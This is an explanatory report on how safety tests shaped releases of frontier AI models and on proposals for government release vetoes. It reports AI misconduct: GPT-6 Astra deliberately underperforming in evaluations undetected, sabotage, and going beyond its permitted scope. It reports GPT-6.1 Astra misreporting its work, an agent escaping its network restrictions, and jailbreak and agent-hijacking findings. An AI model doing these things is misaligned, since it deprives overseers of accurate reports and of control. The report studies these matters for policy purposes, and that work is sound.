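OpenAI decided to treat the agent as a High model because its recent models had each improved a little. If it had judged each improvement separately, its models could have passed the threshold without a decisive result. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5 in August. Neither company had to prove its model was dangerous before acting, which makes sense when the safeguards are ready and mostly inconvenience a few legitimate users. The same reasoning is harder to apply when the only safe response is to keep a model off the market.

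### When outside testers changed a product

AISI's work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 is the best public example of outsiders changing a product before launch. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. AISI could use unfinished versions of the safeguards, read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor users, and switch off individual protections to test the others. It reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI changed the products, retrained some filters and improved how it enforced its rules, and AISI then tested again.

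By the end of testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which are ways around safeguards that work for many different requests. But developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting success, though it says AISI also considered the safeguards much stronger. The work probably succeeded because AISI started months before the launches and could test each fix.

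OpenAI recruited 16 researchers with relevant PhDs to attack ChatGPT agent. VentureBeat reports that they submitted 110 attempts, that 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found two further flaws in ChatGPT agent, but only after its release. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, and could then take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but customers had been using the vulnerable product until then.

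The outcome of AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 was less clear. AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for the test. In response, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, presents the release as having the company's strongest safeguards.

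### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Before giving staff wide access to an early version, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's systems. This was its first such review. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help. In April, Anthropic gave the model to a few partners, for defensive work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* compares this with OpenAI's decision years earlier to hold back GPT-2, a much weaker model. OpenAI was worried about what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic had seen its model produce working attacks.

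Test results clearly shaped the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction. Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The four kinds of danger in that policy don't include cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks it did cover remained low. The company could therefore have sold the model to everyone without violating the policy. Its response to a danger outside the framework is encouraging, but outsiders could not have held it to that response.

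The system card also reports that, late in the process, Anthropic discovered oversights in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a more powerful model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to switch both off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

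Anthropic argues that the finding was minor. When it repeated the test, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It had set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believes the technique got past the filters only for requests in that margin. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic complained nobody had shown it evidence of a broad jailbreak.

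The government's side is less well documented. According to Agentpedia, citing Axios, White House adviser David Sacks claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day.

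If Anthropic is right about the finding, one of the weakest results in the table had one of the most drastic consequences. There was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, so the company and the government could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them in an attack, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things.

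### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a threshold rule affecting a release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

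OpenAI used the time to train Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to build monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. These monitors also run when customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the internal research it covers. OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

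OpenAI released Astra despite other worrying results. On launch day, it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

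OpenAI argued that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI also relied on monitoring as one of the safeguards that justified the release, and that monitoring depended partly on reading Astra's reasoning. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, called the change "an important decrease in monitorability", according to The Stack. He wanted companies to agree on shared limits. OpenAI's 2025 framework has thresholds for dangerous abilities but none for how hard a model is to monitor, so this result did not trigger a set response.

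AISI's result didn't trigger one either. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's tests, Astra sometimes reasoned that an attack was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it considered the attack harmless. AISI had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the company could argue that customers would be using a safer system. Transformer's report on the launch, which covered AISI's tests, was much more pessimistic, describing a powerful model that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control.

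### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. The model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

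The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. The two aims can conflict because a very persistent model may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle.

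This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release, since OpenAI had a launch month in mind and cancelled the launch because of specific results. But it doesn't appear to have published the scores or the level the model had to reach, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether any existing rule required OpenAI to cancel. OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so dropping an update would hurt its business less than dropping its only strong model. A model that misreports its work is also a worse product. And eight days earlier, another OpenAI model had escaped from its training environment.

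OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's evidence that the model exceeded its scope, then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for the same fault. OpenAI may be comparing each model with its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests, where GPT-6 Astra stayed within its scope better than Sol, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI doesn't seem to apply that standard to everything, because it released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor than Sol.

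OpenAI also kept working on the model after the cancellation. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to train the model's base further and use it for new models in the GPT-6 series. By 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model came from the same base, the tests delayed the technology's release by weeks or months and gave OpenAI a chance to correct the model's behaviour.

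### Releases that came before the full results

Companies sometimes release a model before outsiders can see its test results. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This may have been a fair judgement about the risk, but readers could not check it without the test results.

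OpenAI published a system card with GPT-6 Astra but kept working on the tests. On 22 September, 19 days after release, it updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. AISI published its full study of unrequested attacks six days later. A customer deciding on launch day whether to adopt Astra had less information than OpenAI did, and some of it would soon change.

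Outside testing may also not happen. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and describes this as a first for a major model. AISI therefore could not look for problems before customers began using the model.

### Decisions with other causes

Developers also restricted or delayed models in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with a test result.

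| Decision | Main cause | Part played by tests |
|---|---|---|
| June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners | A request from the US government | Small |
| July: OpenAI stops some research work with its strongest models | The Hugging Face break-in | None |
| Announced on 18 August: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Some, from Astra's early cyber results |
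| Until 28 August: OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The break-in and Astra's results | Substantial |
| September: OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | None |
| Autumn: Anthropic discloses a six-week delay in pretraining | Unclear, but Anthropic denies any link to an incident | None disclosed |

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview because the government asked it to, though it objected to this becoming normal practice. It also cited uncertainty about what its tests had missed as a reason for releasing the model in stages. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the model did not reach the Critical level. The model found flaws in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that customers needed government clearance, and according to The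 Next Web (2026), no American company had launched a frontier model this way before.

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the two-week pause announced in August. In its statement of 18 August it mentioned both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results, but on 1 September it connected the pause mainly to the attack. The attack probably mattered more, because the work during the pause was mostly on securing the research systems where it had happened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the attack. OpenAI did this because of the model's behaviour, but only after the model had helped to attack a real company.

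The September pause also followed an incident. On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Fladgate reports that an automatic shutdown had failed, so engineers stopped the run by hand. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. News of this pause and of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra's release came only days apart, but the two decisions were separate. The incident involved a different model, and InfoCity reports that the pause did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra.

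Anthropic's decision is the hardest to classify. Infocom, a Greek technology site, cites a TechCrunch report that the company delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic said the decision was not a response to any safety incident. Its chief executive had called for slower development in September, so the delay may have been a deliberate slowdown. Without a published test result linked to the delay, it is not evidence that testing changed Anthropic's plans.

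### What the record can show

These cases show that a test can affect a release when a developer has decided to take it seriously. They don't show how often that happens, because developers choose most of what the public sees. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, but if OpenAI had dropped the model before anyone outside the company knew about it, the case would not be in the table. Developers also have more reason to publicise their caution than to announce that they went ahead despite a bad result. Casper and his colleagues' review is consistent with this, since companies had documented no specific public response to most of the serious findings it covered.

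Even for the published cases, nobody can know what the company would have done without the test. GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest to judge because OpenAI changed its planned launch month. OpenAI had set no public date for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27 days was delay. Anthropic began preparing its stricter safeguards before Opus 4 and might have used them whatever the results.

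In most cases, the companies responded by adding protection without stopping the release. This isn't necessarily a weakness, since one purpose of testing is to find faults while there is time to fix them. But there is much better evidence that developers added safeguards than that the safeguards worked. Government testers checked the fixes to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and later those to Fable 5, although the public accounts of these checks come from the developers. AISI also tried to check the fixes to GPT-5.5 but could not.

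## Should governments be able to hold back a release?

OpenAI decided for itself to sell GPT-6 Astra and to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Several proposals from late 2026 would let a government make such decisions. China's government can already hold back a chatbot, mainly over what it writes, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model. Neither the United States nor Britain has an agency whose job is to keep a model off the market if it fails a safety test.

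### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make government testing compulsory. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

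The agency would have 30 days for its review. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* describes one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In effect, the NSA could block a release by recommending a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

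The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is milder. It would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill comes from a longer draft that the pair published in June. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), that draft would have the Commerce Department oversee the auditors and would override state laws on AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to let anyone stop a release, so a developer with a bad audit could still sell its model.

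Other bills go further. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stronger AI laws, puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat agreed, a bill's supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

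### A British regulator with power to stop

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's rules. One is that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see a model, and another is that nobody has the power to restrict or halt a release. The rest are:

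- no definition of acceptable harms and risks
- no independent check on developers' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and internal use
- no required evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- weak safeguards for releases that a developer can't reverse
- inadequate liability and compensation
- weak protection for whistleblowers

The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could pause dangerous training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers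 would no longer have sole control over the risk standard, the tests or the release decision.

The government has not called for a power to block releases. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that the prime minister wants countries to agree on by November 2027: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit.

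### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposals for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the most advanced models. Regulators could then block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. An agency such as the US government's testing centre, CAISSI, would set levels of ability that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gives no values for these levels.

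Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to build its successors, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The shorter wait would still give researchers some time to study a new model.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that called for shared measures of AI progress and of how well developers can monitor their models. People Matters reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to focus on monitoring.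 The company's 2025 framework has no such limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

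Two laboratories can get different perplexities from equally good models. Suppose that both models give a certain word a probability of 1/16. The perplexity is 16 if one laboratory's software treats the word as a single token, but 4 if the other's splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but the laboratories would also have to use the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

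According to Infocom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but outsiders can't check the figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could still be one of several warning signs, but it would be a poor legal limit by itself because a developer could make a model much more dangerous by giving it better tools, without changing its perplexity.

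| Proposal | Who would review a model | What the reviewer or regulator could stop |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release, unless the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Apparently nothing |
| *Guardrails for growth* | A new regulator, with evidence from AISI | Training, testing, release and existing services |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or licensed testers | Training, internal use and release |
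| OpenAI's shared limits | Not settled | Not settled |

### What happened with medicines

Amodei wants AI safety rules to be compulsory, as they are for medicines and aircraft. Both have needed government approval for decades, and the results are mixed.

Since 1962, an American company has had to show that a new medicine is safe and works, and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling it. Congress passed the law requiring this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence.

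This caution made patients wait longer for new drugs. By the late 1980s, reviews often took more than two years, and people with AIDS protested that they were dying while they waited. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to target dates for finishing reviews. Review times roughly halved over the next decade.

The deadlines may also have done harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that medicines approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about rushed reviews, but it isn't settled.

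Approval also misses some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A regulator for AI would likewise need to keep monitoring models after release, especially because developers update them, whereas a medicine's formula usually stays the same.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX inquiries found

The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new aircraft design, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. This saves the agency from hiring experts in every part of every aircraft. This arrangement is the closest existing model for AI, where developers already run most of the tests.

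Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A review by ten aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 went further and found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. For example, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

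A veto is of little use to an agency that doesn't understand the product or hesitates to act. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX at any time, but after the second crash it did so later than regulators in China and Europe.

Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf and by banning manufacturers from interfering with their work. An AI law that relied on developers' tests would need to protect the employees who run them in a similar way. It would also need officials with enough expertise and access to the raw test records to notice omissions from a summary.

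### The case for a power to block

A developer collects the revenue from a release but would bear only part of the cost of a disaster. No AI company could pay for damage on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes, so the threat of lawsuits can't make developers as careful as the public would want.

The British committee argues that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". OpenAI released Astra despite AISI's evidence that the model launched unrequested attacks in simulations. OpenAI may have been right, but it made the decision itself and had the most to gain from the release.

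A law could also hold every developer to the same limit, which no single company can do. A company that waited would then not lose ground to domestic competitors who ignored the danger. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause partly because less careful rivals would have carried on without it.

The argument for letting governments hold back a release is strongest for open-weight models. Nobody can recall one after its release, so a regulator can only act before the release.

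A release veto would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because most of it came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The American AI Security Act concerns deployment, so it would probably not apply to such a model. Amodei and the British committee would extend official powers to training and internal use. That would address the danger better, but it would involve officials much more deeply in a company's research.

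### Delay, staff and protection for incumbents

Reviews would slow releases, and some of the delay would do harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who fix them. Sixty days is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to replace it in October, and AISI had a further version by 1 December. If each counted as a substantial modification, one review could still be running when the next began. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report a similar worry in Britain's technology sector, because developers never really finish a model.

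These drawbacks are manageable if the law defines a substantial modification narrowly and lets vetted defenders use the model during the review. Developers also accept delays when they see a reason for them, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The shortage of skilled staff is a more serious problem, because the FAA's experience shows the danger of a regulator depending on the company's experts. But there would be few reviews. If six developers each submitted four models a year, the government would do 24 reviews. About two would be under way at once if each took 30 days, and about four if each took 60. AISI had about 100 staff in May 2026 and tests several companies' models, so a well-funded agency could probably handle the work.

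The American centre has far less money, about $10 million a year. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money, and the agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Regulation can also protect the companies that ask for it. OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in September, including rules on when development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can afford expensive testing much more easily than others. Amodei separately asked in September for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. In response, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission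 (FTC), warned about "moat digging", or using rules to keep competitors out, and said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, Fladgate reports.

Ferguson's warning applies more directly to OpenAI's shared limits than to a government veto. If the leading developers agreed among themselves how capable a model could be, they would be limiting competition, whatever their motives. A public agency could set the limit instead, and let rivals and customers comment. It could also reduce the burden on newcomers by reviewing only the most capable models, as Amodei and OpenAI suggest, and by paying for the tests. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would still face a review that the incumbents' earlier models did not go through.

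### Models from other countries

An American veto can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. A British veto would reach even fewer of the leading models, because American and Chinese companies build most of them. The Commons committee accepts this and wants an international convention on AI safety alongside a domestic law.

A national veto could still give defenders time to repair the flaws that a new model had found. If open-weight models stayed at least four months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, as in AISI's July comparison, even a 60-day review would end before the open-weight models caught up. The argument is weaker for a long ban, since an equivalent model might appear abroad while the American one was still being held back.

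### Are the tests good enough to justify a veto?

Whether to block a model depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and on the cost of each mistake. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *C* the cost of blocking a safe one. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, blocking it is the better choice when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, *p* is 78% for a flagged model, so the regulator should block it unless the harm would be less than about 0.3 times the damage from a wrongful block. For a model with a clean result, *p* is 7%, and blocking makes sense only if the harm would be at least 13 times that damage. A disaster on the scale OpenAI describes could easily do that much harm.

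Weak tests are therefore a greater problem for approving models than for blocking them. If the government approved a model because tests found no danger, the public might trust the model more than the evidence justified. A law could reduce this risk by having the agency announce only that it had found no reason to object, and by leaving the developer fully liable for any harm. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when they have followed the rules.

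### The White House's objection

Trump's Executive Order 14409 provides for government testing but rules out compulsory licensing. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" at the United Nations in September, but an official who thinks AI is dangerous could also support the order, on the grounds that American companies need to stay ahead of China's and that voluntary testing provides much of the information licensing would, without slowing those companies down.

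The voluntary approach has produced results. American developers have agreed to government tests, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without an official order. But it works least well when a company disagrees with the testers or is losing to a competitor, and supporters of a government veto want it for those cases.

There is also good reason to worry that an administration with the power to block releases could use safety as a pretext to punish a company it disliked. The White House has reportedly removed a director of the government's testing centre over his past work for Anthropic. Supporters can answer that officials already have a cruder version of this power in export controls, which they used against two Anthropic models in June. A law with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would be harder to abuse than export controls.

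### What should happen when time runs out?

Any law that sets a deadline for review needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. The American AI Security Act would let the developer release the model. From 1938 until 1962, American law similarly let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly ruling the company's application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. A 1962 law ended automatic release and required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold.

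Larch, the invented model from earlier, shows why the default matters. Suppose its developer expects to earn $10 million a day from it and the review can last 60 days. The developer has records showing that Larch attacked computers outside its task. If the reviewer saw these records, it would require 90 days of further work.

If a developer can release its model when the reviewer misses the deadline, it gains from stalling. A developer that hands over its records on the first day can start selling Larch after about 90 days. If it answers questions slowly and the reviewer runs out of time, it can start after 60 days and earn an extra $300 million. But if the model stays off the market after a missed deadline, stalling loses the developer money. Waiting until day 60 to hand over the records would delay the end of the review from day 90 to day 150 and cost the developer $600 million.

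The reviewer has the opposite incentives. If a model can be released once the deadline passes without a decision, officials know they will be blamed for a dangerous model they failed to examine, so they have a strong reason to start early. They might also reject a model on day 59 just to avoid the risk. If the developer has to wait for approval, officials have little reason to hurry. Taking 120 days instead of 60 would cost the developer another $600 million and the agency nothing, and a government that disliked the company could block Larch indefinitely without giving a reason a court could examine.

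The default also affects the agency's budget. If developers could release a model whenever the agency missed its deadline, opponents of the law could defeat it by keeping the agency short of staff. If developers had to wait for the agency to finish, they would want it to have enough people, much as drug companies accepted fees in return for faster reviews.

A mixed rule would prevent Larch's developer from gaining by withholding its records and officials from blocking the model by ignoring it. The review clock would start only when the developer had supplied a complete file, and would pause whenever the reviewer was waiting for the developer's answer. If the reviewer ran out of time, the developer could give vetted customers access to a model that ran on its own computers, but an open-weight model would have to wait because nobody could recall it. To hold either kind back for longer, the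 head of the agency would have to publish reasons that the developer could challenge in court.
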